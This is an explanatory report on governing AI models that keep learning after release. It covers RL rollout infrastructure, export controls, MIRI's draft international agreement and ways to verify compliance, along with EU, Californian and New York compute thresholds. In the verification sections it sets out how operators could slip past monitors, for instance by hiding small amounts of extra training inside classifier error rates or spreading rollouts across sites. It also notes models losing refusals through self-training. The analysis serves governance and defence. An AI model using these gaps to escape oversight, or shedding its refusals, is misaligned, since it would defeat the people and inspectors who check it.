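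Some of the difference comes from rollouts that the trainer never uses. In the first of Chen and colleagues' runs, the system discarded 60 per cent of its rollouts. If these were as long as the others, each rollout used would require 2.5 forward passes, and the ideal ratio would rise from one generator for every three trainer chips to five for every six. Slow generation probably accounts for most of the rest. A chip has to fetch weights from its memory for each new token, so it works efficiently only when it generates many texts at once with the same weights. Long rollouts take up more memory, so the chip can run fewer at once. Microsoft's rollouts could reach 128,000 tokens, and its engineers found that memory was the main bottleneck at that length.

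Cassano may be right about the arithmetic, but an inspector has to deal with the chips developers now use for training. A large share of these chips, often most, do work that looks like serving. Better inference software would reduce that share, so more of the run would happen on chips that exchange gradients.

### Fireworks borrows chips from Cursor's customers

Fireworks ran the rollouts for Cursor's Composer 2, some of them on chips that normally served customers. Cassano said that when few people were using Composer 1.5, the previous model, Cursor "just grabbed some inference GPUs" to speed up the training run. Fireworks AI's *Cursor Composer 2* also describes production and training as sharing inference capacity. The borrowed chips ran simulated programming tasks and went back to serving when customers needed them.

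The trainer stayed in one tightly connected cluster because Cassano's team could not spread it around the world. The generators ran in three or four distant clusters. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the generators had no direct connection to the trainer and downloaded each new set of weights from ordinary cloud storage.

Updating the generators would be slow if Fireworks had to send the whole model every time. In an example from Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think*, a full checkpoint takes up 1,024 gibibytes (about 1.1 TB), but the average difference between one checkpoint and the next takes up only 20.3 gibibytes, or 2 per cent. The generators already have the previous version, so Fireworks sends them the difference and they reconstruct the new weights exactly.

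The differences are small because of rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 per cent of a generator's weights stay the same from one RL step to the next (*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*). The trainer adjusts nearly all of its precise master weights, but the generators use a 16-bit format that registers a change only if it exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.01, this threshold is about 0.00004. A typical RL adjustment is about 0.000003, so the generator's copy changes only after around 13 steps in the same direction.

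Ordinary network links are fast enough for updates this small. *ROSE* (2026), a paper about running rollouts on serving chips, puts the speed of links to separate serving clusters at 10 to 200 gigabits a second, or 1.25 to 25 GB a second. Fireworks' average update would take 1 to 17 seconds to cross such a link, while a single step's gradients for DeepSeek-R1 would take 54 seconds to 18 minutes. A serving cluster with ordinary links can contribute rollouts even if its connection is too slow for conventional training.

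Other engineers are working on how to share chips between serving and training. *ROSE* keeps the customers' model and the training model on the same chips and stops rollouts when customer demand rises. *ModelLess* (2026) instead hands over a whole group of chips at a time, on the grounds that a second large model takes up memory needed for customers' conversations. This causes a delay of some seconds when the chips return to serving. *RLBoost* (2025) uses spare capacity that can be up to 90 per cent cheaper but that the cloud company can reclaim at any moment. Serving fleets have to be large enough for the busiest hour, so developers have a strong financial reason to use them for training the rest of the time.

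Rollouts still show up in network traffic. A server running a frozen model loads the weights once, while one generating rollouts needs new weights throughout the run. Composer 2's trainer took 5 to 15 minutes per step. Sending one average update every ten minutes would generate about 36 MB of traffic a second, 25 times the text traffic of the 72-chip serving node. This could help the monitors that some proposals would attach to data centres, although the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes updates of only a few gigabytes, which would be harder to detect.

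In Cursor's live retraining, each customer session is a rollout, so the machines generate training data while serving users and don't have to switch between the two tasks. The updates are also much less frequent. Sending one of similar size every five hours would average 1.2 MB a second, slightly less than the node's normal text traffic. An inspector looking only at the serving cluster would see a model answering customers and an occasional software update.

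### Training across distant sites

The trainer is easier to find as long as it needs one tightly connected cluster. DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) relaxes that requirement. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The groups then average the changes in their weights and continue from the same updated weights.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried this with Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, on two nodes with two chips each. They cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB by exchanging data every 500 steps instead of continuously. Each exchange still produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB a second, which their monitor caught easily because inference on the same equipment produced only about 10 KB a second.

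If DeepSeek-R1 were trained with an exchange every 500 steps, and each step took 10 seconds, the exchanges would be 83 minutes apart. Each would involve about 2.7 TB, because DiLoCo normally sends changes at 4 bytes per weight. Even the slowest link in *ROSE* could carry that in 36 minutes. The traffic would average over 500 MB a second, so it would be hard to hide from someone measuring the network, but the training would not need a single giant data centre.

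Miahi and Belilovsky extended the method to RL and reduced the traffic further by sending only changes large enough to survive rounding. On a model with 7 billion weights and exchanges every eight steps, this cut the data per exchange from 30.5 GB to 1.77 GB, and the model learned as well as with ordinary DiLoCo. If the same reduction held for DeepSeek-R1, an exchange would shrink from 2.7 TB to about 156 GB. Longer intervals between exchanges may make the reduction smaller, because small changes accumulate and more of them pass the rounding threshold.

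In the usual version of DiLoCo, each site must still be large, because it holds a complete copy of the model and the data that training keeps for every weight. For DeepSeek-R1, that takes at least 135 chips with 80 GB of memory each. A developer could split a large run among a few dozen medium-sized clusters this way, but not among thousands of home computers.

### Where the danger sits when models learn in use

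Cursor makes its updates centrally, from data pooled across all its users. Only the trainer can change the weights, so an inspector who wants to know what the model has learned can concentrate on one site, or a few if the developer uses DiLoCo. To estimate how quickly the model might improve, the inspector would also need records from the serving sites, which produce the rollouts used as training data. Those sites also hold copies of the current weights. A thief could steal a copy, but it would stop improving without the trainer. The main danger of pooling is that a bad update reaches every user within hours.

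Dwarkesh Patel expects that developers will eventually go further and merge what separate copies have learned at different customers back into the main model, though he admits this may be harder. Training would then happen at many sites, but inspectors would still have a single merged model to test.

If each customer has its own adapter, training can run on almost any serving node because it needs little extra memory. The relevant sites then include every data centre where the provider keeps customers' adapters, rather than just a few. Each adapter affects only one customer, which limits the damage from an accident but not what a malicious customer could do with an adapter that had unlearned refusals. The provider still controls the machines and can keep copies for inspectors. At 2 bytes per weight, a thousand adapters of the size in the example would take up 13.4 TB, which is cheap to store,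 but testing them all would cost far more.

Training is hardest to supervise when the full weights change on a user's own machine, because no provider sees the data or the updates and each owner's machine is a separate training site. The owner must have the weights, so this mainly concerns models that anyone can download. Memory is a further limit. Full training of a model with 7 billion weights takes 112 GB, which two 80 GB chips can supply if the intermediate results stay small. DeepSeek-R1 needs about a hundred times as much memory.

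Private weights are also expensive to run. Patel estimates a penalty of more than 100 times for a single user, because a private model cannot spread the expense of fetching weights over other people's conversations. If a million tokens cost $1 on a shared model, they could cost more than $100 on a private one of the same size.

An owner training the model could avoid most of this penalty, because RL produces many attempts at once (128 per problem in Microsoft's case), and these can share the fetched weights just as customers' conversations do. High costs will discourage people from keeping a large private model as a personal assistant, but will do less to stop a determined group from retraining one. The penalty hardly matters for small models, because the owner has already paid for a machine that would otherwise be idle.

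Training is thus hardest to see on personal machines, which are also the least powerful places to do it. For the next few years, the most capable models that learn in use will probably learn through central updates or adapters controlled by companies that a government can identify.

### US export rules and chips suited to inference

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Chips that are good at inference but weak at training have been difficult to regulate. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with about 15 per cent of the arithmetic speed of its H100 but faster memory, which suits it to generating tokens. The US government began requiring a licence to export it in April 2025, and a few months later agreed to grant licences.

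RL undermines the argument for a lenient policy on chips like the H20, which is that they can serve models but contribute little to training. In Microsoft's largest run, 84 per cent of the chips generated rollouts, work for which the H20's fast memory is valuable. A developer with a modest cluster of strong training chips could use a large number of H20s to supply it with rollouts. The argument still holds for pre-training, in which every chip has to do the heavy arithmetic.

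The newest US rule, in force since 19 November 2026, focuses on who receives the computing. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It also requires a licence for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for certain buyers headquartered in the US. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that issued the rule, said it wanted to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions by renting chips in third countries. Its announcement does not distinguish between training and inference.

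That reasoning still holds fairly well when models learn in use. The same rented chips can serve customers and generate rollouts at different times of day, but officials applying a rule based on the customer and the amount of computing do not have to establish which the chips are doing. Much depends on how officials apply the word "significant". Composer 2's rollouts ran in several clusters that had no direct link to the trainer, and a Chinese developer could divide its rollouts among many foreign data centres in the same way. If officials judged each data centre separately, every share might look small.

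Models that learn from their users create another gap in chip controls. Cursor built Composer 2 on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and Fireworks ran it on clusters in the United States and Europe. If a foreign host ran the latest version of such a model for its own customers and sent records of their sessions back to the Chinese developer, the developer would receive fresh training data without renting any chips. Chip controls would cover this arrangement only if officials treated the host's computing as work done for the developer.

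## A proposed agreement that restricts training and permits use

Officials can apply the newest US export rule without knowing whether the chips are used to train models or run them. Officials enforcing an international ban on large training runs would need to know this if the ban let people keep using existing models.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted such a ban for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. By superintelligence they mean an AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while people kept access to current AI. They acknowledge that governments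 do not yet have the political will for this. The draft is still useful here because it turns the distinction between training and use into legal definitions and numerical limits.

### What the draft would ban and allow

The limits are totals of training computation:

| Training computation (FLOP) | Treatment under the draft | Time to reach it on 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
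| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval in advance, then monitoring | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10²³, in post-training | Banned | More than 73 days |
| Above 10²⁴, in any run | Banned | More than 2 years |

Several existing models exceed the highest limit, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computation a dangerous model would need, and because the amount needed to reach a given ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. People could keep using the models that already exceed the limit. They could also post-train them with up to 10²³ operations, according to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*.

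A developer planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to give the coalition's technical body all the code and training data beforehand. Inspectors from the United States and China would each have to approve the run in writing at the training site, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could ask for checkpoints during the run and order a pause if it saw worrying abilities.

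Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors monitor.

### Why inspectors would have to tell training from inference

Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips or ending their production, but chose monitoring so that people could keep the benefits of current models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of verification methods points out that most chips that run AI can also train it, so inspectors could not take an operator's word that its chips were only serving customers. If inspectors could not determine what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off, so poor monitoring would threaten the permitted services as well as the ban.

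The draft puts few controls on inference, partly because it is much easier to check whether someone is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. Scher and colleagues also judged that the models of August 2025 were probably too weak for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. They warn that if a model could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research through inference alone, governments would have to control use too, with more invasive measures. The judgement about the 2025 models is less secure now because models have advanced a good deal since then.

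### Post-training and learning in use

The draft's wording covers models that learn from their users. It defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters with a learning or search method, and its examples include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and repeated self-play. Cursor's five-hourly updates, SEAL's adapters and the temporary parameter changes made in test-time training all fit this definition. Notes in an external memory do not, because they don't change the parameters.

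The approval procedure would be hard to apply to learning in use. A developer must hand over the training data before the run begins, but data from use do not exist yet. Tab's second training step, for example, needed users' reactions to the version the first step produced. The technical body could approve small changes to a run in advance and exempt activities it considered safe, so it might be able to license a stream of updates. The draft mentions exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but not for learning in use.

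It also leaves open whether successive updates count as one training run or many. A five-hour cycle produces 1,752 updates a year, which would share a single limit of 10²³ operations if they counted as one run, but would each get the full limit if they counted separately.

Even a single allowance of 10²³ operations is fairly generous. It is 2.5 per cent of the computation used to make DeepSeek-R1, and fine-tuning usually takes only about 1 per cent. MIRI concedes that the gains from post-training and inference are poorly understood. It estimates that 10²⁴ operations cost about a million dollars, so 10²² would cost roughly $10,000. The runs in which gpt-oss-120b set records on single problems cost $500, well below that amount, so they would have needed no approval.

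Scher and colleagues warn that future methods making much better use of fine-tuning or inference are a major risk to the agreement, and the draft restricts research that would significantly improve the training of general-purpose systems. A breakthrough in continual learning would probably fall under that restriction. But restricting research would not take away methods that developers already knew when the agreement took effect, such as live retraining.

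### Detecting training from a chip's own readings

Workload classification means inferring from physical signals whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing something else. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide: how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data moving to and from the rest of the computer. The classifier takes each reading once a second and has no access to the model's weights, the training data or customers' conversations.

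Training leaves a physical trace because its backward pass uses extra energy. Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs on nine chip models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Of these, 867 trained a model, 352 ran one, and 185 did other work, such as rendering video or mining cryptocurrency. Their classifier, which takes a vote among 400 decision trees, distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It identified 98.9 per cent of training runs and misclassified 3.06 per cent of other runs as training. It is less accurate when the work is deliberately disguised. Five seconds of readings were almost as informative as thirty.

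These readings do not slow the chip down, which makes continuous monitoring practical. Rahman and Tajdari compare them with a more detailed profiling tool that adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to a program's running time. But a data centre's operator controls the software that reports the readings, and the results assume hardware that stops the operator from switching them off or faking them. The experiments also used at most eight chips at a time, and a classifier trained on consumer chips often failed on data-centre ones.

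### Capping the traffic between machines

Another method is to make the links between groups of chips too slow for training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of 128 chips with fast connections between them and a slow connection to everything else. The slow connection could carry users' text but not the gradients that copies of a model exchange in training. Inspectors would need physical access to the equipment, but not access to the operator's code.

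Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on their two nodes. Training sent about 1 GB a second between the nodes, while inference sent about 10 kB a second. They propose a cap near 1 MB a second, which would have kept the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time. Text, image and video generation all stayed below the cap, although image generation peaked at 700 kB a second.

The operator would need an exception to the cap to load a model, because at 1 MB a second even the smaller form of DeepSeek-R1, at 0.67 TB, would take nearly eight days. If the model is frozen, inspectors can compare the file with the approved version once and apply the cap from then on. A model that learns in use needs new weights repeatedly. An average update in Fireworks' example, about 22 GB, would take six hours to arrive, longer than the five hours between Cursor's versions. Inspectors would have to raise the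 cap or regularly exempt large files from it, and either way they would need to know what the files contained. The cap would also not restrict the training of an adapter inside a single node.

Lucid Computing, a company that is developing such monitors, proposes racks of 72 chips in its design brief *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. Each rack would be just large enough to serve today's biggest models, its outside link would carry at most 125 MB a second, and a router would assign requests to racks at random. The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest on these racks would take at least 350 times as many chips as usual. The design gives weaker assurance about smaller models. The company had not yet built the system or let anyone try to defeat it.

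The cap of 125 MB per second would let a 22 GB update through in about three minutes. But Lucid Computing wants every rack to become a "pure inference appliance", which would make fine-tuning on the rack very difficult and disrupt services that keep a customer's session on one machine. The design makes training easier to rule out partly by removing most kinds of learning from the serving machines.

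### A serving fleet that trains 5 per cent of the time

Suppose the technical body let an operator with 10,000 H100 chips spend 5 per cent of their time on updates and the rest serving customers. If Rahman and Tajdari's error rates held for the whole fleet, their classifier would produce these results in a day:

| Activity | Chip-hours | Chip-hours flagged as training |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 12,000 | 11,868 |
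| Serving | 228,000 | 6,977 |
| Total | 240,000 | 18,845 |

With a complete ban on training, inspectors could treat every flag as a possible violation. Under the proposed agreement, they expect thousands of flags a day, 37 per cent of them false, but they can still estimate total training by correcting for the known error rates. If the operator doubled its training to 10 per cent, inspectors would notice the number of flagged chip-hours rise to about 30,000.

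Smaller differences could go undetected. A fleet that trained 6 per cent of the time, with 2.1 per cent of its serving wrongly flagged by the classifier, would look almost the same as one that trained 5 per cent of the time with 3.06 per cent wrongly flagged. At the chip speed that Scher and colleagues assume, the extra training would add up to 10²³ operations in 12 days.

The permitted 5 per cent is also a lot of computation, about 4.3 × 10²² operations a day. If the operator produced a new version every five hours, each update would use 8.9 × 10²¹ operations, just below the level at which a developer needs approval. Together, the updates would pass the limit for post-training in less than two and a half days. The operator would therefore need no permission if the updates were counted separately, but would be breaking a ban if they were added together.

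The classifier's flags would look much the same whatever the model was learning. The operator could use its allowance to teach a coding model a new programming language or to remove the model's refusals, and the chips would do the same kind of arithmetic. The classifier can detect training and estimate how much is happening, but it cannot identify the update, the data behind it or its effect on the model.

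The 5 per cent also leaves out some of the work that goes into the updates, because the classifier would correctly label RL rollouts as inference. At the ratio in Microsoft's largest run, rollouts would take another 27 per cent of the fleet's time. If the rollouts were customers' own sessions, as in Cursor's live retraining, there would be no separate activity to measure.

### Logging updates and running them again

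Inspectors could still detect training through records if physical signals no longer revealed enough. A hash is a short code computed from a file to identify it, and a model's hash changes whenever its weights change. A developer could register the hash of every version, along with a hash of the data used to produce that version. If inspectors then found a model in service that matched no registered version, they would know that someone had changed it without declaring the change.

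Yonadav Shavit proposed a system of this kind in 2023 for large training runs. Each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory, which inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would keep a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would examine snapshots from a sample of chips, match them to declared runs, and repeat parts of those runs to check that the record was accurate. Shavit also wanted governments to track chips through the supply chain, so that nobody could build up a large unmonitored stock.

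The snapshots can be infrequent because a large run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, so even a small sample will probably include part of the run. Small updates are easier to miss. Inspectors who reran a tenth of a year's 1,752 updates would almost certainly catch a developer that had falsified one in twenty. But they would have only a 10 per cent chance of checking any particular update, and a single bad one could reach every user within hours.

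Newer designs record more of the run. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, take a compact fingerprint of the weights at every update. They link it to fingerprints of the data and of the training algorithm's internal state, then repeat a random sample of updates to check the record. An outsider can later ask whether a given text was in the training data. With this method, training a model with 2 billion weights took at most 1.19 times as long and used 1.11 times as much memory. The extra time would take up about 1 per cent of the example fleet's capacity. Liu and Sharma tested no larger model, and their practical version relies on the developer being unable to tamper with the recording program.

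In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer commits to hashes of its checkpoints before a random draw decides which stretches of training a verifier will repeat. The developer keeps those stretches and can delete the rest. *OVIG* (2026) similarly saves the training state at intervals and replays the steps in between. Longer intervals need less storage but more computation for each check.

Repeating a computation rarely gives exactly the same numbers, because chips may add in a different order and round differently. *SciCheck* therefore compares the gap between the two results with the distance the weights moved during that stretch. This comparison could be less reliable for live updates, which may move the weights so little that rounding accounts for much of the gap.

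An operator with 10,000 AI chips should be able to afford the storage inspectors would need to repeat its updates. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, each update would require about 12 bytes per weight, or 8 terabytes. With one update every five hours, that would come to 14 petabytes a year. Repeating every update would take about as much computation as making it, or 5 per cent of the chips' time, and repeating a tenth of them would take 0.5 per cent.

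Finding somewhere safe to do the work would be harder. The training data would include customers' code and conversations, and the weights are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call a tall order. Lucid Computing, which is promoting a rival method, says developers might also have to redesign their models and software to remove sources of randomness before anyone could repeat their work reliably.

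### Recording what enters and leaves a data centre

Repeating an update can confirm that certain data produced certain weights, but not that the data came from real users or that the registered model is the one answering them. Records of network traffic could help verify both.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for a device that hashes all the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. Inspectors receive only the hashes, while the operator stores the original traffic. Inspectors can later choose any hash and require the operator to produce the matching traffic inside a secure facility. If the operator has altered the traffic, the hash will not match. The operator also gets a copy of everything the device sends out and can check that no customer data or business secrets leave with the hashes.

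Inspectors could use these records to check whether the sessions behind an update passed through the network. They could also pick a customer's request at random, run the registered model on it and compare its answer with the one the customer received. If 5 per cent of answers came from an undeclared version, 59 random picks would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding misreporting that affected 0.1 per cent of records.

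That calculation assumes that inspectors recognise any false record they check. Because one RL step changes so few of the weights in a serving copy, two neighbouring versions will often give identical answers. Rounding differences can also make the same version give two different answers. Cankaya and colleagues leave exact replay to other researchers. They had not built the device, though they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The device records traffic only at the data centre's boundary, so it does not directly observe training inside.

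On-chip monitoring could fill that gap. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that log what they send to one another. Combined with other checks, the logs could support claims about a model's whole history, for example that nobody has ever deployed it without a particular safeguard.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three use equipment, and the others rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip monitoring to give the clearest view, but it might require replacing chips that are not secure enough. They found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, though many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested. The human sources are closer to being ready, and they may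 matter more when models learn in use, because engineers know the purpose of an update, which a power meter can't measure.

### Keeping updates on separate machines

Inspectors could probably still detect training on a serving fleet, but mostly through records that the developer has to keep. If the designs worked at full scale, inspectors could find out which updates the developer had made and what data it had used. They would still have to test the new version to learn how the updates had changed the model. In Shao and colleagues' experiments, training on programming problems that contained nothing explicitly harmful made models less safe, so inspectors who read all of that data would have found little to object to.

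The agreement could make inspection easier by requiring operators to train and serve on separate machines. In the example, 500 chips would train all the time and the other 9,500 would never train. The amount of training would be the same, but any flag among the 9,500 would be an error or a breach. Repeated flags on the same chips would justify a visit. The cap on traffic could stay in place except when a registered version arrived. Inspectors could then concentrate the intensive logging and re-running on the 500 training chips.

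Cursor, which trains centrally, already works roughly this way. The rule would still burden companies that want to train on serving chips when demand is low, or to offer each customer an adapter that updates on the machine where it runs. It would also leave rollouts on the serving machines, so inspectors would need records of which sessions the trainer had used. These burdens are small compared with giving up all training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

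## European, Californian and New York thresholds applied to a model that keeps learning

MIRI's draft agreement leaves open whether a year of small updates counts as one training run or many. The same question arises under existing laws, because they also use total training computation to decide which models they cover. The threshold is 10²⁵ operations in the European Union's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. All three cover some training after release, but a model that learns in use could change a good deal before its total reached any of these thresholds.

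### The European count continues after release

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Systemic risk means a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that is specific to the most advanced models. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now restrict a model's access to the market and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

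The Act is ambiguous about training after release. Article 51 refers to the cumulative computation used for training and gives no end date. But *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced on the European Commission's site, describes the total as covering work intended to improve a model "prior to deployment", such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. A provider could argue from this wording that the count stops when the model is deployed.

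The European Commission takes a broader view in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A provider whose model starts below the threshold should track the model's computation throughout its life, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The total should include any computation that directly contributes to changing the weights, which would cover updates like Cursor's. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

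The guidelines also answer the question MIRI's draft leaves open. A model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run and includes everything the provider later does to develop it, so a provider that released 1,752 versions in a year would have one model and one running total of training compute.

The provider must also keep the documentation up to date and assess risks continuously. Continuous assessment can mean light checks all the time and more thorough ones at regular intervals and before important decisions. The guidelines set no timetable. A provider could plausibly comply by running automatic tests on every version and a full evaluation every few months.

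Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies this extension to the model's whole life cycle. Because every version counts as the same model, one released in July 2025 would still qualify even if it had been retrained every day since, while a new model released that September would not.

The Act also allows exceptions to the threshold in individual cases. A provider can argue that a model above 10²⁵ operations is less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the provider is exempt from the extra duties, but it must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially, which might happen within months if the model keeps learning. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as subject to those duties if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.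 The Act could therefore cover a small model that had learned something dangerous with little computation, but only if someone noticed what it had learned.

### California and New York also count later training

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the 10²⁶-operation threshold for a frontier model covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The definition has no cut-off at release, so retraining on live users counts.

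SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report includes the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

The law does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must instead explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification requires a new report. One developer might require a new report after a fixed rise in scores on tests of dangerous abilities, while another might rely on its own judgement.

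If a model is updated every five hours, gradual changes might never count as substantial unless the developer compares each version with the last one it reported on, not just with the previous one.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow the Californian law closely, so later fine-tuning and RL should count there too. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that large developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A developer on Cursor's schedule would release about 14 new versions in 72 hours and 72 versions in 15 days, so it would need to save the version involved in an incident for investigators to examine.

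An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have treated a covered model as a new one after more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations of fine-tuning, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The governor vetoed it in 2024. A fixed limit like this is clearer than "substantially modified", but it would not cover a large change in behaviour that took little computation.

### How long learning would take to reach a threshold

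The guidelines give a simple formula for estimating the training computation of a large language model:

*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *P* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from two operations per weight in the forward pass, a multiplication and an addition, and about four in the backward pass. The Commission offers the formula for models that use all their weights on every token. Many large models use only some of their weights on each token, and for these *P* should be the number used, called the active parameters. Kimi K2.5, the base for Composer 2, has about 32 billion active parameters.

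With 32 billion active parameters, training takes 1.92 × 10¹¹ operations per token. The table compares two rates of learning:

| | 5 billion tokens every five hours | 1 trillion tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per day | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 1.92 × 10²³ |
| Time to add 10²⁵ operations | 5.9 years | 52 days |
| Time to add 10²⁶ operations | 59 years | 1.4 years |

Both token volumes are assumptions. The lower one is consistent with Cursor's statement that it draws on billions of tokens per cycle. The higher one is about 42 times as large and would occupy more than 2,200 H100 chips at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. It would fit a very popular service, or a developer that added a lot of simulated practice to its users' data.

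A real model would start partway to the threshold because of its pre-training. Suppose the developer first trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Learning after release would then bring the total to 10²⁵ after 4.2 years at the slower rate or 37 days at the faster one.

The margin of error in the compute estimate could also hide slow learning. The European Commission accepts estimates that the provider believes are accurate to within 30 per cent. For this model, 30 per cent of the pre-training total equals about six months of updates at the slower rate. The provider is still supposed to include those updates, but a regulator would struggle to tell from the total whether it had.

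Providers may estimate training computation from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they are in use, their maximum speed and the average share of that speed they reach. This is harder when the same machines both train the model and serve customers, because the provider must separate the time spent on each. Counting the tokens used in updates avoids this problem.

Leading models generally pass 10²⁵ operations before release, so their providers already have the extra duties, and the European rules set no higher threshold that further learning could cross. Counting the operations used in later learning matters most for models that start below 10²⁵ and grow.

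### When another company does the training

When a company retrains a model that somebody else made, the European Commission treats that company as the provider of a new model only if the retraining significantly changes the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission uses a threshold for the retraining computation of one third of the computation used to train the original model. The rule doesn't apply to a provider that retrains its own model.

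In the example, one third of the original computation is enough to train on another 5 trillion tokens. A company would train on that many tokens in about seven months at the slower rate and in five days at the faster rate.

If the company doesn't know how much computation went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations for an original model that poses systemic risk, or one third of 10²³ for an ordinary general-purpose model. The example model is below 10²⁵, so the lower threshold would apply, and the slower learner would reach it in about a week. A company could therefore become a provider far sooner just because the original developer kept its figures secret.

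The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently use as much as one third of the original model's training compute. Its *General FAQ* presents this as an advantage, because most companies can adapt a model without taking on a provider's duties. A company that reaches the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data used to make them. If the original model posed systemic risk, however, the company must also take on the full duties for models with systemic risk.

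The rule would almost never apply to individual customers. Suppose a customer trains an adapter on 10 million tokens a day. This takes about two thirds as much arithmetic per token as training all the weights, so the customer would need roughly 2,000 years to reach one third of the original computation. A thousand such customers would together reach it in about two years.

Whether the computation used for the updates should be added together depends on who makes them. In a footnote to the guidelines, the Commission names control over the weights as an important factor, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online interface. If the provider holds the adapters and runs the training, there is a good case for treating the updates as the provider's own. They would then belong to the original model's life cycle, and the one-third rule would not apply.

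### Behaviour can change long before the total does

A model's behaviour can change quickly even when its training computation rises slowly. In the self-training experiments in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, most of the decline in refusals came in the first 200 steps. At the slower rate in the example, 200 updates would take six weeks and add computation equal to less than 2 per cent of the European threshold. The comparison is rough, because the experimental models were much smaller and their training steps were not equivalent to Cursor's updates, but it suggests that a model's behaviour could change substantially before a reporting deadline.

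An AI system's behaviour can change without adding to its total training compute. For example, Shao and colleagues measured a drop in refusals in a coding agent that had only added notes to its memory.

A model's computation count can also rise quickly without the model becoming much more dangerous. A model that spent 52 days learning about new software libraries at the faster rate would add 10²⁵ operations to its count and might be no better at anything harmful.

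The one-third figure is only a guide, so the Commission could still find that a modification that used little compute had changed a model significantly. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) advises companies to consider carefully whether their work continues the original life cycle or creates a new model. Most companies will probably check the compute first, because they can calculate it without testing the model.

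Under Recital 111 of the Act, the threshold should be adjusted as algorithms and hardware improve, and tests of ability should be added. The Commission made reviewing the compute threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). A different number would change which models the law covered, but the compute count would still not reflect what a model had learned.

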